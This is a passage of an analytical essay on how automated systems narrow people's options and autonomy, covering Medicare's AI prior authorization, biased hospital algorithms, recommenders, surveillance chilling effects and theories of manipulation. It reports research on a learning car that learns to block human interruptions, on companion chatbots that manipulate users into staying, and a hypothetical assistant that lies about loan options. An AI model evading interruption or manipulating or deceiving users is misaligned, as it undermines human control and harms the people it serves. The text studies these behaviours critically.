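The government has a reasonable case for some kind of review. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, and Yaver (2026) acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that this can encourage them to order too many. For the trial, officials chose procedures they thought were open to fraud or often of little value to patients. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, officials told Tahir (2026) that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous".

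Hanson examined letters that Medicare administrators sent to the companies during the first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors by late February. In Washington state, doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters, and officials questioned the company's pattern of denials. A patient who receives a blank letter knows that Medicare won't pay for an injection but isn't given a reason they could dispute. The New Jersey and Arizona companies mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed the main problems.

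The letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. The best evidence of the effect on patients is an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. It found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. A delay this long harms someone in pain, even if the procedure is eventually approved.

Records of Medicare's experiment with AI prior authorization became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says they show "widespread delays and denials of care". Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. Whether 5,944 is a lot depends on the number of requests. 1310 WIBA's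 *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026) reports that insurers in other American programmes denied between 12% and 18% of standard requests in 2025. The experiment's denial rate would be above that range if there had been fewer than about 33,000 requests, and below it if there had been more than about 50,000.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. Missing letters and a website that opens late are ordinary administrative failures, and the published figures do not separate denials that began with a program's recommendation from the rest. A denial has the same effect on the patient's option set whether or not AI was involved. A wealthy patient can still pay for the injection, so for him only the cost *c* has changed, but a patient who can't afford it has lost the option.

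### Opportunities lost without a refusal

People can also lose an opportunity that nobody told them about. A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high cost as a sign of poor health. But Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected.

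The patients left out received no refusal, so they had nothing to appeal against. Only a comparison of scores and medical records across thousands of people could reveal the loss. The algorithm may have predicted costs accurately, but the mistake was to use cost as a substitute for need. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe a similar problem in criminal justice, where developers want to predict who will commit another crime but have data only on rearrests.

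Obermeyer's team later worked with its manufacturer to have the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The study became a standard example for regulators, and in 2024 the US health department told hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to look for discrimination in similar tools.

Automated decisions about benefits have gone wrong on a similar scale. Between 2013 and 2015, a system in Michigan called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided with no human involvement and found about 93% of the accusations were wrong. Those accused faced heavy penalties, and the state took money from some people's wages and tax refunds.

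A further problem in hiring and lending is that many institutions may use the same system. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday in California, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and that every one rejected him. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. Whatever the court decides, a shared system can turn one mistake into a rejection by every institution that uses it. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse the same good applicant only once in 3,125 cases (0.2⁵). If they all use the same score and cut-off, all five will refuse one good applicant in five, even though no lender has become less accurate.

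### Counting options

The simplest way to measure a loss of this kind is to count the options before and after. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three plausible conditions on freedom of choice lead to exactly this rule:

- All sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them gives the person a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
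- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

To see why, take four options *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The sets {*w*} and {*y*} rank equally because each holds one option. Adding *x* to both means {*w*, *x*} ranks equally with {*x*, *y*}. In the same way, {*x*} ranks equally with {*z*}, and adding *y* to both means {*x*, *y*} ranks equally with {*y*, *z*}. So {*w*, *x*} ranks equally with {*y*, *z*}, whatever the four options are. The same reasoning works for larger sets, so only the number of options affects the ranking.

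The rule is seriously flawed because it counts trivial options as much as vital ones. If a bank withdrew a customer's mortgage and offered her two new colours of credit card, the rule would imply that she had become freer. It also ignores how similar options are, so a choice between a red car and a blue car counts the same as a choice between a red car and a train, though the train gives a traveller much more flexibility. Pattanaik and Xu recognised this problem, which comes from their third condition. The economist Amartya Sen objected more generally that we can't judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering how good the options are, since three terrible options give someone less freedom than three excellent ones.

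A natural fix is to weight each option and add up the weights, but the measure would then depend on who chose them. If the weights came from the person's own preferences, shortages could also distort the measure by changing what that person wants.

Counting is more useful when an investigator counts the people who can reach one important option. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by comparing how many equally sick Black and white patients received extra help. An auditor could also send a lender pairs of applications that differ in one detail, or measure how long patients wait for approval. Investigators using these measures do not rank one option against another, because they have already decided that health care or credit matters.

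### Empowerment

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a more sophisticated measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much influence an agent's actions can have on what happens next:

*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is the agent's action and *S*′ is the later state. The mutual information *I* is how much someone would learn, on average, about which action the agent took by seeing only the later state. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, *p*(*a*), so empowerment uses the *p*(*a*) that makes *I* largest. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

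If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. Four reachable outcomes give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and one gives 0. A bank that provides ten application forms that all lead to the same refusal increases the number of actions available to an applicant, but not the applicant's empowerment.

Empowerment also accounts for unreliable institutions. Suppose a patient can either request a treatment or decline it, and the hospital follows her wishes 90% of the time but does the opposite in the other 10%. Her empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the hospital always followed her wishes. If the hospital decided by coin toss, her empowerment would be 0, even though both outcomes would still be possible.

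The table applies the measure to the borrower's three loans, worth 10, 6 and 2 to her. She can also go without a loan, which is worth 0, so she starts with four outcomes.

| What happens | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 bits | 0 |
| The scoring system withdraws A | 3 | 1.58 bits | 4 |
| The scoring system withdraws A and B | 2 | 1 bit | 8 |
| The scoring system withdraws C | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0 |
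| The assistant misleads her about A | 4 | 2 bits | 4 |
| The lender adds a penalty of 5 to A | 4 | 2 bits | 4 |

When the assistant deceives her, her empowerment stays at 2 bits. She could still take loan A, and the formula counts every action open to her, even those she would never take because of her beliefs. Empowerment therefore does not capture manipulation. Conversely, Wall imagines a person who deliberates among several options and picks the only one that was ever available. He feels he has a choice, but his empowerment is 0.

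The measure also misses some constraints, such as the penalty on loan A, because an outcome that becomes more expensive is still reachable. It treats the loss of C, which she didn't want, as equal to the loss of A. Researchers could define the outcomes more finely or leave out actions she can't afford, but they would then have to decide what she can afford and which differences between outcomes matter.

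Some recent work uses empowerment to train AI assistants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Evan Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a conventional assistant 78% of the time. An assistant of this kind might well protect its user's agency but reduce someone else's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues placed an assistant in simple simulated worlds with several people. When they trained it to increase one person's empowerment, it sometimes reduced another person's control over the same surroundings.

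That result has a parallel in lending and policing, where the person using the system is usually not the person it constrains. A credit-scoring program may give a bank more control over its losses but leave an applicant with fewer loan options. An evaluation that measured only whether the program empowered its user would rate it well.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025) propose a measure of human power that addresses some of these problems. It is based on how well people could achieve many possible goals, allows for their limited rationality, and gives extra weight to those with little power. Because it does not assume people always find the best action, it could in principle reflect some effects of deception. Its designers still have to choose which goals to include and how much inequality to tolerate.

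### Which lost options harm autonomy

Most lost options don't harm a person's autonomy, such as when a shop stops selling a brand of tea or another applicant gets the job. Other losses reduce autonomy in only one part of life, as when a smoker lacks autonomy only over cigarettes. Rubel and colleagues call this a lack of local autonomy, as opposed to global autonomy. A single refused loan is usually a local loss, whereas six months in jail removes control over nearly everything.

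Losing an option can even help someone live as they wish. Wall calls some options "enticing" because people tend to take them up once they are available, and he points out that such options can draw people away from their own plans. A gambler who asks a betting site to block his account has fewer options afterwards, but he may well have more control over his life. Unlike someone refused by a lender, the gambler asked to lose the option, so a measure of options would have to record who closed them and why.

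One way to decide which losses matter is to list the basic options that everyone needs. According to Wall, liberals broadly agree that these include political activity, intimate relationships, expressing opinions, choosing associates and choosing an occupation. Such a list would easily cover wrongful arrest, which interferes with every option on it. It would probably also cover biased hiring software and government surveillance that discourages people from speaking freely. The list is public and applies equally to everyone, so a regulator could use it without asking about each person's private plans.

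Wall objects that a list of basic options leaves out what particular people need. He describes a man who has organised his life around a family farm. If the farm closes, the man can still choose another occupation, but he can no longer live the life he chose. Wall calls options like this "vital", and they differ from one person to another. A loan for a tractor might be a minor convenience to a hobby gardener and vital to this farmer. A credit score only estimates whether each of them will repay, so a lender who looked only at the score would not find out how much a refusal would harm them.

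However, if people had a right to every vital option, nobody could close an unprofitable farm or refuse a risky loan. Wall therefore separates an *interest* in an option from a *claim* to it. The farmer has an interest in keeping his way of life, but he has a claim only if that interest is strong enough to justify imposing duties on other people. Wall offers no formula for balancing these interests, but he insists that a society that lets the farm fail for the sake of efficiency should admit that it has put other people's economic interests ahead of the farmer's autonomy.

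This seems the right way to treat a sound refusal by a bank. An applicant who could not repay still loses something she wanted, but she has no claim to other people's money on terms she can't meet. An applicant refused because of a stranger's debt has a much stronger complaint, even though she loses the same number of options. The difference is whether the institution had a good reason. An investigator can't learn that from the options each applicant lost and has to examine the evidence and the rule behind the decision.

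Face recognition requires a similar judgement. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using it, which prevents wrongful arrests of this kind but also gives up leads to real offenders. Detroit adopted a narrower rule after settling a lawsuit over one of these arrests. According to Yu and Wessler, its officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. This slows police down somewhat but denies them little that they could legitimately want, since an investigation ought to find independent evidence anyway. The rule works only if officers follow it and tell judges where a suspect's name came from.

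The choice is harder when both kinds of mistake are unavoidable. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests for a medical procedure, 8,000 would help the patient and 2,000 would not. On a lenient setting, a reviewing program refuses 1,200 of the useless requests and 100 of the useful ones. On a stricter setting, it refuses 1,800 useless requests and 400 useful ones. The stricter setting saves the cost of 600 useless procedures but denies 300 more patients a procedure that would have helped them. A measure of lost options can give the figure of 300, but somebody has to decide whether the savings justify it.

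In the Medicare pilot, private companies make part of that decision. Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to these companies. They earn a share of the savings, so they have a financial reason to prefer the stricter setting. A company loses its payment when a patient wins an appeal, which counters this incentive, but only for patients who appeal. If 40 of the 400 wrongly refused patients appealed and won, the company would lose its payment for those 40 and keep it for the other 360, unless poor quality scores reduced its pay. Medicare could weaken the incentive to prefer the stricter setting by asking independent doctors to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody had appealed.

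## When fewer options change what people want

People who lose an option sometimes stop wanting it. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), a book named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are too sour to eat. An adaptive preference is one that has changed to fit the options a person has.

Elster, a social theorist, used the fable of the fox and the grapes to challenge utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster also pointed out that if people's wants adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so these utilitarians would have no basis for choosing one over another.

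In the model of choice, the option set *S* shrinks first and the person's preferences *V* follow. Prunkl lists adaptive preferences with manipulation and deception as harms to authenticity, although their cause is a constraint. That classification fits the damage but could mislead an investigator. Whoever narrowed the options may not have meant to change anyone's preferences, so a search for manipulative messages would find nothing. A survey of unmet demand would also miss the harm, because the people affected no longer want what they lost.

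Many changes of this kind are harmless. Elster's example is a farm labourer who at first resists moving to the city for factory work but comes to prefer city life once he has tried it. Elster counts this as learning, because the labourer would still prefer the city even if he could go back to the farm. People can also deliberately train themselves to want what they can get. The fox's change of heart, by contrast, happens "behind his back", and he would presumably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

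### What recommender systems leave out

A recommender system chooses which of a platform's items each user sees. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes how this works on social media. The platform removes posts that break its rules, then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores these by how likely the user is to engage with them, and rearranges the highest-scoring ones so that they don't all come from one source.

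Few people may ever find the items that are left out. Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the viewing that comes from recommendations starts with the 100 titles in the top corner of a subscriber's homepage. Subscribers can search for the rest, but they have to know what to look for.

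Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom work at Netflix, estimate that showing a title to an average user triples the chance that they will watch it. They also compared the users who are shown a title with average users who are not, and split the difference in viewing into three parts. More than half of the difference (51.3%) came from the first group's existing inclination to watch, and only 6.8% from the basic effect of seeing any recommendation. The other 41.9% arose because the recommendation system picks out people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect.

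A system that changes what people watch may also change what they like. It might do this through anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to a number one has just seen. It might also do it through repeated exposure, since people often grow fonder of things as those things become familiar.

Suppose that documentaries make up 40% of what a viewer would like to watch but only 20% of what her homepage shows. If her taste closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, documentaries will make up about 26% of what she wants after a year. Her viewing will then seem to confirm that 20% was nearly right. If the homepage went back to 40%, her taste would recover only to about 36% after another year. The monthly rate is invented, and the true rate could be zero.

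### Evidence that recommendations change tastes

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiments on anchoring, three laboratory studies in which people saw a system's predicted rating for an item before giving their own. In the first two, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it. Their ratings moved towards the prediction, even when the researchers had altered it. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the alteration and depended partly on how reliable participants thought the system was. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), the same team tested whether displaying the ratings differently could reduce the bias.

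These studies show that people's reports of what they enjoyed are easy to influence. They are weaker evidence about lasting tastes, because someone who gives a comedy an extra star just after seeing a high prediction may not choose more comedies next month. Participants who trusted the system may also have treated its prediction as information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment, supports this possibility, since it found that recommendations changed people's beliefs about the recommended items and led them to look for more information. If participants did treat the prediction as information, the change is in *B* and may be reasonable.

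In a much larger experiment, improving a recommender spread viewing slightly more widely, contrary to the fear that better recommenders push everyone towards the same few hits. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some kept a frozen version of the recommender, while the others received each improvement as Netflix released it. Those who received the improvements played 1.2% more distinct titles, and a standard index of viewing concentration fell by 1.2%. Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles, and the least popular half of the catalogue hardly benefited.

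Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix at the time, measured what people played, not what they would have liked under other conditions. Both groups also had a personalised recommender throughout. The experiment therefore cannot show whether years of recommendations had already shaped every participant's tastes.

Researchers have more directly tested how recommendations affect political opinions. For *Short-term Exposure to Filter-bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. Each person's exposure was short, so the study doesn't show what months of slanted recommendations would do.

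Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did find an effect over a longer period, in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. They randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues, but those who switched away from it showed no comparable change in the other direction. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If tastes change in this way, removing a filter may not undo its effects.

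There is good evidence that recommenders change what people choose, and some evidence that they can change opinions. It is plausible that they also make people stop wanting what they no longer see, but no field experiment has yet tested this well.

### Acts that people avoid because someone may be watching

Surveillance leaves all lawful acts available but makes some feel riskier, which raises their cost *c*. The clearest studies concern June 2013, when newspapers revealed how much internet data the US National Security Agency was collecting.

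Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban". Views fell by about 20% after the revelations, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* looked at 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Reading the Wikipedia articles was legal, as were almost all of the searches.

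Later in 2013, the writers' organisation PEN America asked more than 520 American writers about their behaviour. Because of surveillance, 28% had cut back on social media or avoided it, 24% had avoided certain topics by phone or email, and 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular subject. Writers with strong feelings about surveillance may have been more likely to answer. The traffic studies don't have this problem, but they can't fully exclude other explanations, such as declining public interest in terrorism.

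None of these studies was about AI. But software that can search millions of messages or faces makes it much cheaper to watch people. Reports of wrongful arrests after face matches also give even law-abiding people a reason to stay away from a protest with cameras.

The studies measured what people did but not what they wanted. A woman who stops going to political meetings out of fear still wants to go, so at first she is only constrained. If she says five years later that politics bores her, her wishes may have adapted to the constraint, as the fox's did, or they may have changed for other reasons. Researchers could learn more by offering people like her a way to take part that they believed was anonymous. Those who accepted would have wanted to take part all along. The downward trend Penney found could reflect either lasting fear or fading interest.

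### Whether an adapted preference is one's own

Elster thought adaptive preferences were not autonomous because a blind mechanism produces them. Donald Bruckner objected in 2009 that this reasoning would rule out too many preferences. He described a widow who, after mourning, gradually stops wanting to share her life with her late husband and starts wanting to share it with someone new. She didn't plan the change, but it would be odd to say the new wish isn't hers. Bruckner also argued that adapting to one's circumstances tends to make people happier. He thought we should presume that an adapted preference is rational and autonomous unless the person rejects it on reflection, or would if she reflected.

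Natalie Stoljar replied to Bruckner in a chapter of *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). She is mainly concerned with people who have absorbed norms that oppress them, such as a girl who comes to prefer housework because her family never allowed her anything else. The girl may well approve of both her preference and how her mother taught it to her. Bruckner's test would then count her as autonomous because her upbringing had shaped her so thoroughly.

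Stoljar finds a better test in Elster's remark that necessity cannot have shaped a want if the person is free to act on it and also free not to. The fox fails this test because he was never free to eat the grapes. But if the test is taken literally, a short man who gives up hope of playing professional basketball fails it too. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum uses that example to argue that the test needs a moral standard. She contrasts the man with Vasanti, a poor woman in India who stayed with a violent husband and regarded the violence as part of a woman's lot. Unlike the short man, Vasanti lacked something that everyone has a right to.

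Harriet Baber thinks Vasanti's preferences may not have changed. Vasanti may have judged that a home with a violent husband was better than living on the street, and she would leave at once if she had somewhere safe to go. Stoljar can accept this description. She argues that people can reason perfectly well about their options and still lack autonomy because those options are terrible.

Serene Khader takes a position between these. She agrees that some adaptive preferences are bad for the people who hold them, and defines the troubling ones as those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for it, and would not have formed in good conditions. But she denies that they are generally failures of autonomy. A woman who goes hungry so that her male relatives can eat may have thought hard about the religious values behind her choice. Khader fears that officials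 who declare such women non-autonomous will feel entitled to overrule them. She later allowed that these preferences sometimes reveal compromised autonomy.

Stoljar's answer to the fear of coercion is convincing. A government that tried to restore the women's autonomy by withholding health care until they ate properly would reduce it further. One can think a preference is not fully autonomous and still refuse to override it, just as liberals generally don't force Jehovah's Witnesses to change their beliefs about blood transfusions.

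Bruckner's presumption seems right for most recommender systems. A viewer who has drifted away from documentaries has lost little that matters, and can search for one whenever she likes. The presumption is much weaker where the hidden options are jobs, housing or education, which people need to direct their own lives.

### A user who never sees the alternatives

Suppose a jobs site never shows a nurse the management jobs she is qualified for, because users with similar histories rarely click on them. After two years she says she has no interest in management. She would probably pass Christman's reflection test, because nothing about this preference seems foreign to her. Stoljar points out that even the fox in the sour grapes fable passes, since wanting the grapes frustrated him and he felt better once he stopped.

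However, Christman says that a lack of exposure to alternatives can distort reflection, so the nurse can't take the test properly until she has seen the posts the site filtered out. An investigator could recruit 1,000 nurses who say they have no interest in management and show half of them the vacancies for three months. If 60 of those 500 applied for a post, compared with 10 of the others, the site's filter had probably helped keep about 50 nurses from applying.

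The result would still need interpreting. Some of the 50 may have already wanted such a job without knowing that any were available, while the advertisements may have persuaded others. Researchers would have to ask them afterwards whether they stood by the decision. The 440 who saw the vacancies and did not apply are harder to judge. Many presumably like nursing, but an adapted preference can also persist after the options return. Stoljar cites a report from an American town where many men lost their jobs when a factory closed. Their wives became the main earners, yet both partners still described the husband as head of the household.

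### Restoring options and helping people reflect

If the nurse would apply as soon as she saw a management post, the site only has to show her some. This remedy treats her case as a constraint and doesn't require anyone to decide what she ought to want. In most cases it also has to come first, because encouraging her to think about management would do little good, and might be cruel, if the posts remained hidden or closed to her.

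When people have adapted more deeply, they may also need help to question the preference. Brown proposes that recommenders should explain their choices. In one of Brown's hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslims because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Not knowing this, she concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. The nurse could make a similar mistake by assuming that the site has judged her unsuited to management. If the site explained that it had based its recommendations on other nurses' clicks, she could disregard the pattern.

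Brown would also have platforms ask users what they want to see, because behaviour is a poor guide to it. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may like it, hate it, or have looked away to talk to their spouse. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott and colleagues in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time, which suggests that they did not endorse all of their use. Asking is an improvement, but it works badly for options that users don't know about. The nurse would probably tell the site that she was happy with the jobs it showed her. The site would do better to show her some unfamiliar jobs before asking her.

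Surveillance calls for both remedies in a different form. A government that stops monitoring political meetings restores the option only if people find out and believe it, so it needs independent checks that the public can trust. Someone who has lost interest in politics may need more, such as an invitation from friends who still attend. Stoljar, following Catriona Mackenzie, accepts this kind of non-coercive public support, including subsidies and information campaigns.

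*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the change in preferences directly. It would compare a person's expected preferences under a given system with those under a baseline system, and cap both the shift in any single step and the total shift over a period. The second cap is important because adaptation can be slow. A limit of 2 percentage points a month would allow the documentary viewer's taste to drift from 40% to 26% in a year, but a limit of 10 points a year would not.

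But the caps would apply to welcome changes too. Brown recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. A strict cap might have prevented the recommendations that helped her. After a large shift, a platform could instead show the user what has changed, offer some of the things she used to choose, and let her decide which she prefers.

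## Threats, pressure and interfaces that obstruct leaving

Adaptive preferences usually form slowly, after an option is gone, but a threat can burden an option and disturb a person's judgement at the same time. An app can do the same by hiding its cancellation page and making users feel guilty for looking for it. In the model of choice, such an act changes the cost *c* as well as the beliefs *B* or the preferences *V*, so undoing the harm may take two remedies.

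### Manipulation of options

*Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare* quotes Faden and Beauchamp's broad definition of manipulation, which includes "non-coercively altering the *actual choices* available to the person". Bioethicists call this manipulation of options. According to *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*, it can involve adding or removing options, offering incentives, or making threats that the person could resist.

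Suppose a bank adds a £20 fee to paper applications to get customers to use its chatbot. Faden and Beauchamp could call this manipulation, but in the model of choice it is a constraint, because the customers understand the fee and their values haven't changed.

The same threat can coerce one person and not another, because a threat falls short of coercion if the victim can resist it. In one standard example of coercion, a woman has breast reconstruction surgery because her partner threatens to leave her if she doesn't. Another woman might refuse, even under the same threat. Both face the same loss if they refuse, but only the first finds it too great. On the model of choice, coercion by threat and the milder manipulation of options are therefore both constraints, and they differ in how bad the added consequence is for a particular person.

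Joel Rudinow described a manipulator who manoeuvres someone into having very few options. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, hesitated to call this manipulation and suggested "maneuvering" or "railroading" instead. He compared such manoeuvring to herding cattle, which works by changing the animals' surroundings, and manipulation proper to riding a horse, where the rider controls the animal itself.

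The comparison is helpful but too simple. Smith's plan worked only because the admitting officer cared what happened to him. Almost any constraint short of physical force relies on what its victim wants, just as a low fence holds cattle only if they are unwilling to jump it. Such a constraint is also manipulation when it changes those wants or gives one of them more weight than it deserves.

### Pressure

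Some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joel Feinberg's scale, which runs from compulsion through coercion and manipulation to persuasion and requests. The pressure view explains why people call nagging and emotional blackmail manipulative even when they involve no deception. Most of its supporters claim only that such pressure is one form of manipulation, since a well-told lie can manipulate someone without pressuring them.

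Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation typically combines coercion with deception. Someone who uses peer pressure, for example, may also exaggerate how much the victim's friends will disapprove. But peer pressure can work without exaggeration, so manipulation doesn't always combine the two.

Pressure is hard to place in the model of choice because an unpleasant feeling can be both a cost and an influence on judgement. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese food and sulks. She already knew what he wanted, so she learns nothing new from the sulking. Hansel is trying to make his preference count for more than their agreement allows, which is an influence on *V*. But his sulking also makes dinner less pleasant, so the Lebanese restaurant now has a higher *c*.

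One can tell these effects apart by imagining that the cost disappears. Suppose Gretel knew that Hansel would cheer up as soon as they ordered, whatever the restaurant. If she would then choose Lebanese food, she had been giving in to avoid a bad evening. If she would still give in because she felt guilty, the sulking had affected how she weighed his wishes against hers.

On Noggle's more recent theory, from 2025, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Pressure manipulates people when they give in against their own judgement of what would be best. Gretel makes this mistake if she gives in while thinking she ought to insist, but not if she sensibly decides that the restaurant isn't worth an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether manipulative pressure always works like this. The theory does at least explain how two people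 can give in to the same pressure when only one of them has been manipulated.

### Lies about which options exist

An assistant could falsely tell the borrower that the lender no longer offers loan A. She then takes B and loses 4, just as she would if the scoring system had withdrawn A. Loan A is still available, but it is useless to her while she believes the lie.

This is deception and not yet a constraint, because she could still get the loan if someone told her the truth. A customer who had heard about A from a friend could ask for it and get it, whereas if A had really been withdrawn, no customer could get it, whatever they had been told. An investigator could therefore check whether people who never heard the lie got the loan.

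The lie also creates a constraint if it is hard to check. Suppose the only way to ask about A is to wait on the telephone for three hours. A borrower who suspects the truth must still wait, and one who believes the assistant won't even try. Correcting the lie would leave the second borrower facing the same wait as the first, so the lender would also have to answer the telephone sooner to help either of them.

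### The car that learns to tailgate

A thought experiment about self-driving cars is a good test of the distinction between manipulation and constraint. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both learn by trial and error, with a reward for travelling quickly and a small penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to stay close, since the reward for going faster outweighs the penalty. Later there is snow on the road, and Adam badly wants to slow down but can't safely.

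El Mhamdi and colleagues write that the cars have found a way to "manipulate" Adam. Prunkl retells the story as an example of manipulation but describes the car as coercing its victim.

On the model of choice, this is a constraint. Tailgating makes braking more dangerous, and Adam judges that danger correctly. His values haven't changed, since he has always wanted to avoid a crash. The car hasn't exploited a weakness either, because anyone with good judgement would share his fear. "Coerces" is more accurate than "manipulates", though coercion normally involves a threat or deliberate force, and nobody in the story intends either.

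A small change to the story would make it a case of deception. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car travels 25 metres each second. If both cars brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its brakes come on. That is 37.5 metres for a human driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, but only 2.5 metres for a computer that reacts in a tenth of a second. Suppose Bob's car follows Adam's at 10 metres and would stop in time. If Adam judges the gap by human standards, he will wrongly think he can't brake. He could then regain the option of braking just by learning how fast Bob's car reacts, which wouldn't help him in the original story.

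El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a remedy that changes what the cars learn. Earlier researchers had worked out how to stop a single machine from learning to avoid human interruptions, but that isn't enough here, because Bob's car learns from Adam's braking. The new condition is that interruptions must make no difference to what any car learns from a given experience:

*P*(*Q*′ | *Q*, *s*, *a*, *θ*) = *P*(*Q*′ | *Q*, *s*, *a*)

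Here *Q* is the cars' current estimates of the reward that each action will bring, *Q*′ is one car's next estimate, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action taken, and *θ* is the probability that an attempted interruption takes effect. The equation requires the probability of *Q*′ to be the same for every value of *θ*. The cars must also keep trying every action in every situation, so that interruptions don't leave gaps in what they learn.

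If each car tracks only its own actions, the designers can meet this condition by having cars signal every interruption and exclude those moments from their learning. Bob's car would then have no reason to tailgate, and Adam could brake again. In this story, the remedy works without changing anything in Adam's mind. But if he were still afraid to brake after Bob's car had turned off the road, the constraint would have caused a second harm, and he would also need reassurance or practice.

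### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, especially after a long conversation. Companies that earn money from the time people spend with AI companions have a reason to use that moment to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now".

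In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and is owned by a public benefit corporation. It gave no manipulative replies, so a companion app evidently doesn't have to respond this way.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured how well the tactics worked. They asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

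| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time participants stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
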